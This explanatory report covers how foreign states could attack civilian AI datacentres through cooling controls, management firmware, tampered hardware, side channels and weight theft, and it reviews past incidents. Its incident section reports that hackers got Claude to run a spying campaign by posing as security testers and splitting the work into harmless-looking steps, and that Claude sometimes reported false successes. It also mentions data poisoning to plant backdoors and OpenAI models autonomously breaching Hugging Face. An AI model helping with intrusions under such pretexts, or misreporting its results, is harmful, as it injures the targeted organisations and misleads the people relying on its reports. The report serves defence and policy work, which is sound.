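# Protecting civilian AI datacentres from state attack, and national dependence on American AI technology

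## What is an AI datacentre, and why would a foreign state attack one?

An AI datacentre is a building or campus that holds thousands of AI chips, with the power, cooling and networks they need. Companies train AI models there by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until each model performs well. They then run the finished models for customers. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough chips can run the model without the permission of the company that made it.

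Most of the computing behind advanced AI takes place in civilian datacentres. A datacentre is civilian if a company owns and runs it for commercial customers, even if a government is one of them. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), names China and Russia as likely attackers. It predicts that such states will steal intellectual property, or sabotage AI systems that armed forces, industry or critical infrastructure rely on.

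### From the grid connection to the chip

Electric power is the usual measure of a datacentre's size, and the research group Epoch AI estimates it from satellite images and permits. In late November 2026 the largest site was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1,246 megawatts of capacity for its computing hardware. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which serves the AI developer Anthropic, had 1,037 megawatts, and Stargate Abilene in Texas, which serves OpenAI, had 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Epoch's site estimates are rough, with about four in five falling within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Epoch projects 2,263 megawatts for a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin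 by 2028.

Abilene is a good example because Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* tracks its construction building by building. Electricity comes from the Texas grid and from gas turbines on the campus, and passes through two substations, one of 200 megawatts and one of a gigawatt. Sites like this typically keep diesel generators for when the main supply fails. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that the plans for one Anthropic datacentre include 238 of them.

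Almost all of that power ends up as heat. Coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it to chillers, large refrigerating machines outdoors. Rows of chillers show up clearly in satellite pictures, so nobody can hide a site of this size. The people who build it are also hard to vet because there are so many of them. About 3,000 workers were at Abilene in July 2025.

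Pumps, chillers, power equipment and door locks depend on building-control networks, which engineers call operational technology. Outside contractors often manage these systems remotely, according to *Cyber security risks for users* (2023), guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA). An attacker could therefore stop the AI chips without access to them, by shutting down the cooling.

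The chips inside the halls sit in racks, which are cabinets a little over two metres tall. A current rack from NVIDIA, the leading AI chipmaker, holds 72 chips in 18 trays of four. It draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary datacentre. According to The Decoder, each of Abilene's eight buildings can hold up to 50,000 chips, which would fill about 700 of these racks.

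NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture*, a reference design for the cloud companies that buy its chips, connects this hardware with four networks. Individual sites may differ in detail.

- A very fast network joins the chips within each rack.
- A chip-to-chip network joins the racks to one another, so that thousands of chips can work on one model.
- An access network links the chips to storage and to customers.
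- The management network lets operators start, configure and repair servers remotely.

The management network is the slowest of these, but it may be the most useful to an intruder because it leads to a small controller inside each server. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* explains that administrators can use these controllers to reconfigure a server and replace its most basic software, even while the server is switched off.

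Storage machines hold the training data and saved copies of the weights. The system software consists of operating systems, programs that divide machines between customers, and schedulers that assign jobs to the chips. A separate group of servers runs these controls, and firewalls separate the site's network from outside networks.

### Four firms on one site

Several companies divide these responsibilities at Abilene. The datacentre stands on a campus of Lancium, which handles the power supply together with Crusoe, according to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*. Crusoe built the datacentre and operates it. According to press reports quoted by the technology writer Siegler, Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own it, and the cloud company Oracle is the tenant on a 15-year lease. Oracle owns the chips and rents the computing power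 to OpenAI, which uses it for its models.

The campus is probably divided among several companies because of money. Epoch AI puts its capital cost at $31.2 billion, and land with a power connection, building finance, chips and AI research are separate lines of business. Other sites divide the parts differently. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) describes a campus in Milam County, Texas, where a SoftBank subsidiary builds and operates the site and SoftBank will own the hardware. The owner and user can also be competitors. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, which develops its own models, as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user.

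Security duties split along the same lines. NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes the operator responsible for everything from the physical security of the building up to the software that schedules jobs, and for keeping tenants isolated from one another. The tenant is responsible for its own software and for controlling who may use the machines it rents. The end user is responsible for the application and its data. Abilene doesn't fit this model neatly, because the operator's role is divided between Crusoe, which runs the buildings, and Oracle, which supplies the computing. An intruder who moved from the cooling controls to a server and then to the model weights would pass through systems run by Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI in turn, and each firm might see only the activity on its own systems.

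When a cloud company rents machines to anyone, its customers may not know one another. Feldman (2026) points out in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that a Chinese company does not need to hack its American rivals if it can rent the server next to theirs.

### What a state could want there

Ordinary datacentres attract spies because they hold so much of other people's data. AI datacentres also hold models, and the think tank New America criticised governments for treating these sites like any other datacentre. State attackers, meaning a government's own hackers and spies or groups working for them, could have several aims.

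Security specialists sort possible harms by which of three properties they damage. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with it, and availability means that it works when its users need it.

| Target | The state's goal | Property at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Theft, to run the model itself | Confidentiality |
| Unpublished research methods | Theft, to build better models of its own | Confidentiality |
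| Customers' data | Spying on the people and organisations that use the service | Confidentiality |
| Training data, weights or servers that stay in use | Sabotage, so that the system fails or misleads its owner | Integrity |
| The computing service | Disruption, to deny it to a rival | Availability |

Sabotage would be the hardest of these to notice. An attacker could, for instance, add doctored examples to the training data to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes an otherwise normal model misbehave. Disruption would be obvious. British guidance for owners, NPSA and NCSC's *Data centre security* (2023), rated it less likely than attempts to acquire or degrade data. That judgement is now dated, because in March 2026 drones hit Amazon datacentres in the Middle East and caused temporary outages, as Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*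 (2026) reports. Three months later, American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) called "continuity of compute", the ability to keep AI datacentres running through attacks and failures, critically important to the United States.

The motive for an attack may well grow stronger. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for the highest of five protection levels defined by the research institute RAND. The requirements are mainly for a company whose models are close to doing AI research without human help, since each model could then speed up work on the next. A foreign state would have strong reasons to steal such a model or, failing that, to use sabotage or disruption to stop its rival from having one.

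*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society. Of all the proposals, they gave the highest importance score to a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers, so some of its other recommendations deserve a little caution. That concern doesn't apply to the deterrence strategy, because Irregular can't sell deterrence by governments.

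### Why the weights are valuable, and why they are defensible

IAPS estimates that a frontier model's weights take hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, data and labour to produce. A thief gets the finished model, and needs far fewer chips to use it than the developer needed to make it. The weights take up around a terabyte or more. A tray of four NVIDIA GB300 chips has 1.152 terabytes of memory and a full rack has about 21, so a model of one or two terabytes would fit in a single rack, and Abilene has room for more than five thousand. Serving millions of customers would take a great many racks, but a state that wanted the model for its own hackers or weapons designers could manage with a few.

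The thief would also escape the restraints on the original developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reviews the evidence on AI risks, says stolen weights pose risks similar to those of open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to run. But the thief has no reputation or commercial position to protect, and the stolen model may have no safeguards.

The size of the file also helps the defender. Nobody can memorise a terabyte of numbers or pass it on in conversation, so a thief has to move the file itself, which is why IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible". I would not rely on size alone, though.

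In NVIDIA's reference design, a single tray's one-gigabit management link could carry a terabyte in a little over two hours, and its 400-gigabit storage link could do so in 20 seconds. The size of the weights protects them only where the operator limits and watches the traffic leaving the site, because a file this large stands out there.

Research methods are much harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some of the most valuable ideas fit into a few sentences, and participants in RAND's expert workshop thought one could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A state needs chips, data and engineers to make much use of a stolen method,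 but one that has them can use it in every model it builds afterwards. Methods are also found on laptops, in documents and in researchers' heads, so a well-guarded datacentre protects only some of them. That share should rise if models take over more of the research, because more of the work would then happen on the datacentre's own chips.

Someone can also imitate a model without breaking in to steal its weights. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the law firm Wiley's summary of guidance from the American standards agency NIST, describes this technique, called distillation. The imitator sends the model large numbers of questions, usually by automated means, and trains a smaller model on the answers. The smaller model then resembles the original in the areas the questions covered. An air gap around the weights (the absence of any network connection to the outside world) would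 not prevent this if the company also offers a copy of the model to the public, so the company has to spot suspicious customers instead.

### The AI stack

An AI service runs on layers of hardware and software that engineers call the AI stack. The chips are at the bottom, followed by the servers that hold them and the networks that connect them. System software makes the hardware usable, a cloud service rents it out, and the model runs on top. Each layer may come from a different company, but a supplier can have influence well beyond its own layer. NVIDIA, for example, sets requirements for its partner clouds that cover computing, storage, networking, security and the management of server fleets.

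A datacentre's owner and its chip and software suppliers are also subject to the laws of their home countries, so a government may have to defend a site that foreign companies own and supply. When it plans the site's protection, it must consider what those companies' governments could see, change or withhold.

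## What have states done to datacentres and AI companies so far?

Iran has attacked civilian datacentres with drones. Russian hackers have read the email of Microsoft's executives, and Chinese hackers have spent years inside American telephone and utility networks. But there is no confirmed public case of a state hacking into an AI datacentre or stealing a leading model's weights.

| Case | What the attacker hit | How well established |
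|---|---|---|
| Strikes on Amazon sites in the UAE and Bahrain, March 2026 | Datacentres | Amazon confirmed the damage and Iran claimed responsibility |
| Further strikes on Amazon in Bahrain, April and July 2026 | Datacentres | Bahrain confirmed a fire in April, but the July claims are Iran's alone |
| Intrusion at OpenAI, 2023 | A staff discussion forum | Press reports, with no known link to a state |
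| Intrusion at Microsoft, 2023–24 | Company email, then some source code | Microsoft confirmed it and named a Russian state group |
| Google engineer's theft of files | Plans for AI chips and datacentre software | A jury convicted him, but any role of the Chinese state is unclear |
| Espionage with Anthropic's Claude, 2025 | About 30 outside organisations | Anthropic's own account |
| Volt Typhoon | Energy, water, transport and communications networks | American and allied agencies blame China, which denies it |
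| Salt Typhoon | Telephone and internet companies | American and allied agencies blame China, which denies it |

### The strikes on Amazon's datacentres

On 1 March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, drones struck two datacentres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS first wrote on a status page that "objects" had struck one site, "creating sparks and fire", according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Firefighters cut the power to the building and its generators. AWS did not acknowledge the drones until the next day, in a statement reproduced in w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war*.

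AWS said Iran's attacks on its datacentres caused structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, led to water damage from firefighting (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region, according to Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*.

AWS splits each of its regions into at least three availability zones, which are joined by very fast links and all lie within 100 kilometres of one another. They are far enough apart that a fire or power cut in one should leave the others running, and customers who want protection keep copies of their systems in more than one zone. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the usual recovery plans failed because the strikes took out two of the three UAE zones at once.

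Recovery was still incomplete more than six months later. AWS had warned at the start that it would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). On 15 September the company gave up on recovering data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Most customers had restarted elsewhere by then, using backups or data they could still copy. AWS planned to replace the wrecked equipment and promised news of its services "in the coming months", according to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026).

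Some of the losses in Bahrain may date from after 1 March. The first strike impaired only one availability zone there, but InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) describes damage across several. UNN's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain* reports that Iran claimed another hit in April, and that Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack. In July the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, said its cruise missiles had "destroyed" Amazon's central data infrastructure in the country. Amazon, Bahrain and the United States had not responded when *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (Kamiar, 2026) reported the claim.

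Iran says it hit the sites on purpose. The Revolutionary Guards gave Amazon's support for the American military as their reason, Haranas reports. The Iranian news agency Fars said the March strike in Bahrain was meant to expose such centres' role in enemy military and intelligence work. The American military does run some of its work on AWS, including, according to Kahn, some intelligence tasks that use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Whether the strikes interrupted any of this work is unknown. Fars singled out the Bahrain site, but the drone there landed nearby while the two UAE sites took direct hits, which fits the Iranian account poorly. The drone may have missed, or Iran may have supplied the reason afterwards. Iran's intentions in July are clearer, because the Guards named Amazon's building as their target.

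These physical strikes show that a government at war will attack a commercial datacentre. AWS's guards, fences and cameras are meant to keep intruders out and cannot stop drones. There is no sign that anyone entered a network, copied data or tampered with a model, so the strikes don't show whether Iran could hack a datacentre.

Chan notes that earlier software faults at AWS caused outages around the world, while the drones caused only local ones. A cyberattack on software that many sites share might therefore do wider damage than a bomb, although engineers can usually repair software much faster than a burnt-out building. But this evidence comes from accidents, and no state has publicly been shown to have caused such an outage on purpose.

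The Amazon sites were general cloud facilities, and most of their customers could move their work to datacentres in another country. Moving would be much harder for the user of a giant AI campus such as Abilene or Colossus 2, because few other places have enough chips. An attacker might not need to hit the server halls. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the Financial Times that knocking out some of a site's chillers could take it fully offline.

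### Break-ins and spying at AI companies

Attacks on AI companies have mostly reached the systems their staff use for work. In early 2023 an intruder stole details of the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed it. The intruder is not thought to have obtained training data, algorithms or customer data, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), which summarises a New York Times investigation. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but made no public announcement.

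The New York Times also reported that OpenAI did not inform the FBI, because its executives believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, so the breach should not be counted as a state attack. The case is more useful as evidence about disclosure, since the public learned of the breach from journalists in July 2024, more than a year after it happened.

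The Russian intrusion at Microsoft is much better established. Microsoft disclosed it in January 2024 and blamed a group that the American and British governments link to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. (Chinese hackers had read American officials' email earlier in 2023 with a stolen Microsoft signing key, but that was a separate case.)

In November 2023 the Russian hackers began trying common passwords on a limited number of Microsoft accounts, keeping the number of attempts low to avoid detection, until one worked. That account belonged to an old test system and had no multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The hackers then took over an old test application that still had wide permissions in Microsoft's corporate network, and used it to read the email of senior executives and of security and legal staff. Microsoft detected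 the attack about seven weeks after it began. In March 2024 Microsoft said the hackers had used secrets from the emails to reach some of its source code and internal systems, but that it had found no evidence that they had compromised the systems it hosts for customers.

Insiders already have some access, so they have less need to hack. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI datacentres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. To convict someone of economic espionage, a jury must find that the thief intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would, but not that the government ordered it.

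Other states are trying to place or recruit insiders too. Gekker and colleagues describe attempts to recruit employees and to win remote jobs by deception. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its 2026 stock market filing that people using false identities "have been" seeking jobs there. Anthropic was describing something that had already happened, not just a possible risk. The article, which summarises a Financial Times investigation, also mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff.

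Chinese companies have also copied American models from the outside by distillation, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, warned about this together with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said that these firms had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) over millions of interactions since late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaign, which does not mean that it directed it.

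### When the AI does the hacking

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude in a spying campaign that targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

The hackers told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing, and divided the work into steps that looked harmless on their own. Claude then searched the targets' networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and collected passwords. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. The hackers got into a small number of the targets. Claude sometimes reported false successes, such as passwords that did not work, which slowed the hackers down.

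These figures come from Anthropic alone, and some outside researchers complained that it had published too little technical detail for anyone to check them. The hackers used Anthropic's service much as a customer would and did not break into the company itself. The worry for datacentres is that AI lets a state attempt many more break-ins with the same number of skilled people.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. No state was behind the attack. Co-founder Clement Delangue, quoted by DW, found it "mind-blowing" that the whole attack happened autonomously. Investigators have often treated sophistication as a sign that a state was responsible, but this case makes it a less reliable sign.

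### Chinese hackers in telephone and utility networks

The largest campaigns on record hit other kinds of infrastructure. In February 2024, American agencies and their allies described in detail a Chinese state group that Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon. Its hackers had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years.

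They usually got in through routers, firewalls and remote-access equipment, then relied on stolen passwords and on administration tools already installed on the machines, which made them look like ordinary staff. Their choice of targets made little sense for spying. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to move from office computers to operational technology so that it could disrupt these services in a crisis or war. The agencies warned that it could, for example, interfere with the cooling of server rooms.

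Salt Typhoon, a separate Chinese group, breaks into networks to spy. By the end of 2024 the White House had counted nine American telecoms companies among its victims. The hackers collected records of who had called whom, obtained some private communications of people in government and politics, and reached the systems that telephone companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. In August 2025 agencies from 13 countries linked the campaign to three Chinese technology companies that they said supply China's military and intelligence services.

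The group may also have breached a datacentre company. Nextgov/FCW, a news site covering American government technology, reported in June 2025 that officials had listed Digital Realty among the likely victims. Digital Realty leases datacentre space to cloud and telecoms firms around the world. The report relied on unnamed sources and did not establish that the hackers had accessed any customer's servers.

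New hacking groups keep appearing. In August 2026 the FBI and NSA warned of another in *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

### Could the same hackers breach an AI datacentre?

Concluding from the record of Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon that China could also break into AI datacentres requires assuming that the datacentres are about as easy to enter as the telephone companies were, and that a hacker who got in could reach something valuable.

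There is decent evidence for the first assumption. Datacentres also depend on routers, firewalls and remote-access equipment, often from the same manufacturers. Microsoft runs some of the world's largest datacentres, and hackers entered its corporate network by guessing a password. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five protection levels, which is meant to stop criminals but not skilled state hackers. Anthropic objects that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

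On the other hand, telephone companies are unusually easy targets. Many run equipment from several different decades, some of it inherited through mergers, and the law requires them to include a means of wiretapping calls. The owner of a new AI campus can choose all its equipment at once and leave out connections it doesn't need.

Whether the second assumption holds depends on what the attacker wants. At OpenAI and Microsoft the intruders read messages, and nobody has reported that they reached any weights. To steal weights, an intruder would have to get from the office network to the storage machines and then copy out a terabyte or more without being stopped. Stopping the chips may be much easier, because an intruder could attack the cooling controls without reaching the weights. Volt Typhoon's access to utilities is therefore better evidence that a state could disrupt an AI datacentre than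 that it could steal a model from one.

### Why the lack of known thefts proves little

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of anyone stealing model weights as of December 2025. None appears to have come to light in the year since. The press reports of November and December 2026 describe weak defences and attempts at spying, but no known theft.

A company might not notice that its model had been stolen, because copying a file leaves the original in place. The victims of Volt Typhoon failed to spot intruders for years, and companies with weak security are also the most likely to miss a theft. A company that did notice might keep quiet, as OpenAI did in 2023, unless the law required it to report. Governments may know of cases that they keep classified. A state that had stolen a model would also have good reason to hide the theft, since the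 owner would otherwise fix the weakness the state had used.

The silence is more reassuring if a theft would be likely to become public. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that someone initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a state has stolen a leading model's weights. If such a theft had a 30 per cent chance of becoming public, hearing nothing should lower their estimate only to about 15 per cent. If it had a 90 per cent chance, their estimate should fall to about 2 per cent. The cases above suggest that a 30 per cent chance of a theft becoming public is more realistic than 90 per cent, though nobody has measured it.

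A company that has lost nothing has no theft to announce, so silence is at least as likely without a theft as with one. By the same arithmetic, silence isn't evidence of a skilful thief. It can lower the estimated probability of a theft by a little or a lot, but it can't raise it.

States may also have had less need to steal models than their interest in AI suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download legally, were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The distillation campaigns also hint that Claude's weights had not been stolen, since a company that already had them would have little reason to send Claude millions of questions. But a government that had stolen a model might not share it with its own companies.

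## How could a state get into a commercial AI datacentre?

Hackers entered Microsoft's network by guessing a password, and Linwei Ding copied Google's files while he worked there. A state has many other routes into an AI datacentre, including the supply chain and the cooling system. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the standard catalogue of these routes, lists 38 "attack vectors", or ways for an attacker to get closer to a model's weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and found real examples of most of them.

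| RAND's category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a software flaw that the owner has not fixed |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Planting a weakness in the software that checks logins |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less protected copy of the same data |
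| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Tampering with machine-learning software |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reading secrets from a chip's emissions |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planting a device inside the building |
| Supply-chain attacks | 3 | Compromising equipment that the company buys |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

RAND also rated how feasible each vector would be for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states working on a top priority. Eight vectors were probably out of reach for the three weakest classes, which include criminals and disgruntled employees, but feasible for one or both of the two strongest. Attackers well below the level of a leading state could therefore use most of the vectors on the list.

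The scores describe a single operation against an average technology company with only basic defences, so a well-defended datacentre should be harder to break into. But a state can try repeatedly. If each attempt had a 20 per cent chance of success (an invented figure) and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 89 per cent.

RAND's experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but disagreed much more about physical access, supply chains, spies and what the most capable states can do. RAND's catalogue covers only ways to steal model weights, so it is a poor guide to sabotage or disruption.

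IAPS used interviews and other input from 21 experts to identify three attack techniques it considers neglected: reading secrets from hardware emissions, tampering with hardware before delivery, and moving stolen weights out of the site. It gave priority to weaknesses that are specific to AI hardware, need a state's resources to exploit, or fall between the responsibilities of several suppliers. Its choice is based on informed opinion rather than measurement, and RAND's experts were especially divided about emissions.

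### Stolen passwords and software flaws

An ordinary network intrusion exploits out-of-date software or people who give away their passwords. Almost any attacker can try it. The intruder usually gets into one account or machine, then looks for wider access from there. Each company on the site is responsible for its own accounts and software.

States have an advantage in zero-days, which are software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. RAND points out that once a state has developed the tools to use them, it spends little to attack one more target. Known flaws are becoming more dangerous too. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), notes that attackers now exploit newly published flaws much sooner than they did in 2018.

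A state could also rent machines through a front company. If customers share hardware, it might break out of its own isolated environment and reach the underlying server. If the operator doesn't clear a chip's memory between jobs, the next customer may find traces of the last one's data. The operator has to keep customers apart, but it relies on chip and software makers for the tools to do so. A site with a single user largely avoids these risks.

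### The management network

The management network gives an intruder far more control than a typical employee's account, because its controllers can replace each server's firmware, the software that runs before the operating system starts. Guo and Tomlinson say that tampered firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that one compromise here can spread across a whole cluster of servers.

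These controllers have a poor security record. Researchers at NVIDIA examined controller firmware from the supplier AMI, which server makers across the industry use. They found 18 flaws, built nine working attacks and got from the controller into the server's operating system without a user's password.

In August 2026 HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, presented scans of controllers from many manufacturers. The news site TechSpot reports that he found more than 86,000 exposed to the public internet, and that 54 per cent of these had at least one critical flaw. He also scanned 126,761 controllers inside company networks, and nearly 29 per cent of those had at least one. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* names Dell, HPE and Supermicro among the makers of affected products.

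Moore counted servers of every kind, so his figures don't show how many AI datacentres have the problem. A competent operator would keep its controllers off the internet. The figure for internal networks is more worrying, because an intruder who has stolen an employee's password may already be inside them.

Criminals can exploit old flaws in some controllers. Finding new flaws and hiding in firmware for months takes more skill, which a state is more likely to have. Closing this route requires work from the firmware's maker, the server's manufacturer and the datacentre operator.

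### Tampered hardware

A supply-chain attack happens before the equipment arrives, so the site's guards and firewalls cannot stop it. The buyer has to trust everyone who designed, made and transported each part. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) explains that most chip designers no longer own advanced factories. They send their designs to a manufacturer and rely on it to follow them exactly.

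Someone at the factory could add a hardware Trojan, a hidden circuit that does something the designer never intended. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates one in a wireless device with an AI chip. The Trojan hid the AI model's weights in the device's ordinary radio transmissions, and a nearby receiver reconstructed them. This worked with four models, and the device kept working throughout. A datacentre's AI chips have no radio and run far larger models, so a Trojan there would need some other way to get the weights out. It could more easily leak a short secret, such as an encryption key, or corrupt a calculation.

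Altering a chip at the factory probably requires a state, or someone with similar control over the manufacturer. Tampering with software is much easier. In December 2022 an attacker got a malicious package into a test version of PyTorch, a program widely used to train AI models.

Many datacentre parts come from China, whose government could pressure the companies that make them. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) names several Chinese suppliers of American technology companies, and Techstrong IT gives China's share of American imports of power equipment.

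| Component | Chinese role | What a tampered part might do |
|---|---|---|
| Printed circuit boards | Victory Giant Tech is a supplier | Hide an extra component among the server's chips |
| Optical transceivers, which send data along fibre cables | Innolight is a supplier | Interfere with traffic between machines |
| Liquid cooling | Lingyi iTech and Feilong are suppliers | Leak or fail, so that chips overheat |
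| Batteries | Over 40 per cent of US imports | Fail when the main power does |
| Transformers and switchgear | Nearly 30 per cent in some categories | Cut the site's electricity |

The parts that could leak data are mostly different from those that could stop the site. A transformer, for example, could stop the site but never handles a model's weights. American dependence on China is shifting towards power equipment. The trade war has pushed many server makers to move production out of China, but the country is still the world's largest producer of electrical equipment, according to Digital Watch's *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment*.

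The Coalition for Prosperous America's *America’s AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot* puts American imports of datacentre power equipment at more than $70 billion in 2025, compared with nearly $580 billion for computing hardware. The coalition lobbies for trade protection, so it has an interest in stressing the danger. Other regions depend on China for different parts. KrASIA's *Chinese suppliers set to gain from global AI boom despite trade tensions* reports that in Southeast Asia, non-Chinese brands dominate the main cooling components and Chinese firms mostly supply secondary ones.

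Manufacture in China is not evidence that a server was tampered with. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) cites a 2018 Chinese attack through Supermicro servers as an example of tampering. But Supermicro, Apple and Amazon all denied the press report of that attack, and nobody has publicly produced an altered board.

China could also prolong an outage by holding back spare parts. Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government, expect it to delay shipments if an attack disables an American datacentre. They also describe a $20,000 attack that could shut a $2 billion datacentre for six months to a year, as Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. They were told that attackers had already stolen intellectual property from one company's AI datacentre. The public version of their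 study leaves out the company's name and the details of the $20,000 attack, so outsiders can't check either claim. Long repairs are still plausible, because large transformers can now take up to five years to arrive.

### Why inspection on arrival is not enough

The most detailed way to inspect a chip destroys it, so an inspector can examine only a small sample. One building at Abilene can hold 50,000 chips. If an attacker had altered ten of them, an inspector who destroyed 100 chips at random would have about a 2 per cent chance of finding an altered one. Destroying 1,000 would raise that to only 18 per cent, at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars per chip. The odds are better if the attacker has altered every chip in a batch, but the inspector must still recognise a tiny change among billions of correct circuits.

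Faster tests exist, but they find less. According to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), companies that assemble systems have no practical way to screen incoming chips at the speed and scale they need. The researchers propose measuring each chip's power use and looking for anything unusual. They developed the method for common microcontrollers, which are far simpler than AI chips.

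Parts also keep arriving after the site opens. Hardware in a large AI datacentre fails every day and sometimes every hour, as Guo and Tomlinson note, so technicians are always fitting replacements. Suppliers also send firmware updates, and a malicious update could compromise a clean part. If the flaw is in the design itself, a part can pass every inspection because it matches its design.

Manufacturers are responsible for their factories and shipping, and the operator for choosing its suppliers. But so few companies make the key AI hardware that even a large buyer has limited power to demand better security.

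### Emissions from chips and cables

A working chip draws varying amounts of power and gives off heat, sound and electromagnetic signals. In a side-channel attack, an attacker measures these effects to work out what the chip is doing. The weakness is physical, so software updates can reduce it but seldom remove it.

The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes attacks that recovered a model's design, its weights or its users' inputs in this way. Much of that research used small models or simple devices, but there is also some evidence from datacentre chips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) recorded the power use of NVIDIA H200 chips in five-second stretches as they ran 17 open models and 25 other kinds of computing job. The study aimed to identify which kind of work a chip was doing, which is much easier than reading a model's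 weights.

Recovering a terabyte of weights from power readings looks impractical. An encryption key is a better target because it is short and may unlock much other data. The attacker, most likely a state, needs a sensor close to the equipment or a program running on it, so it usually gains access some other way first.

IAPS thinks AI chips are probably poorly protected against such attacks, but notes that secret designs make the chips hard for outsiders to study. That secrecy may help explain why RAND's experts disagreed. The chipmaker is responsible for reducing the emissions and the operator for keeping sensors away, but datacentre security standards rarely require enough protection against these attacks.

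### Insiders

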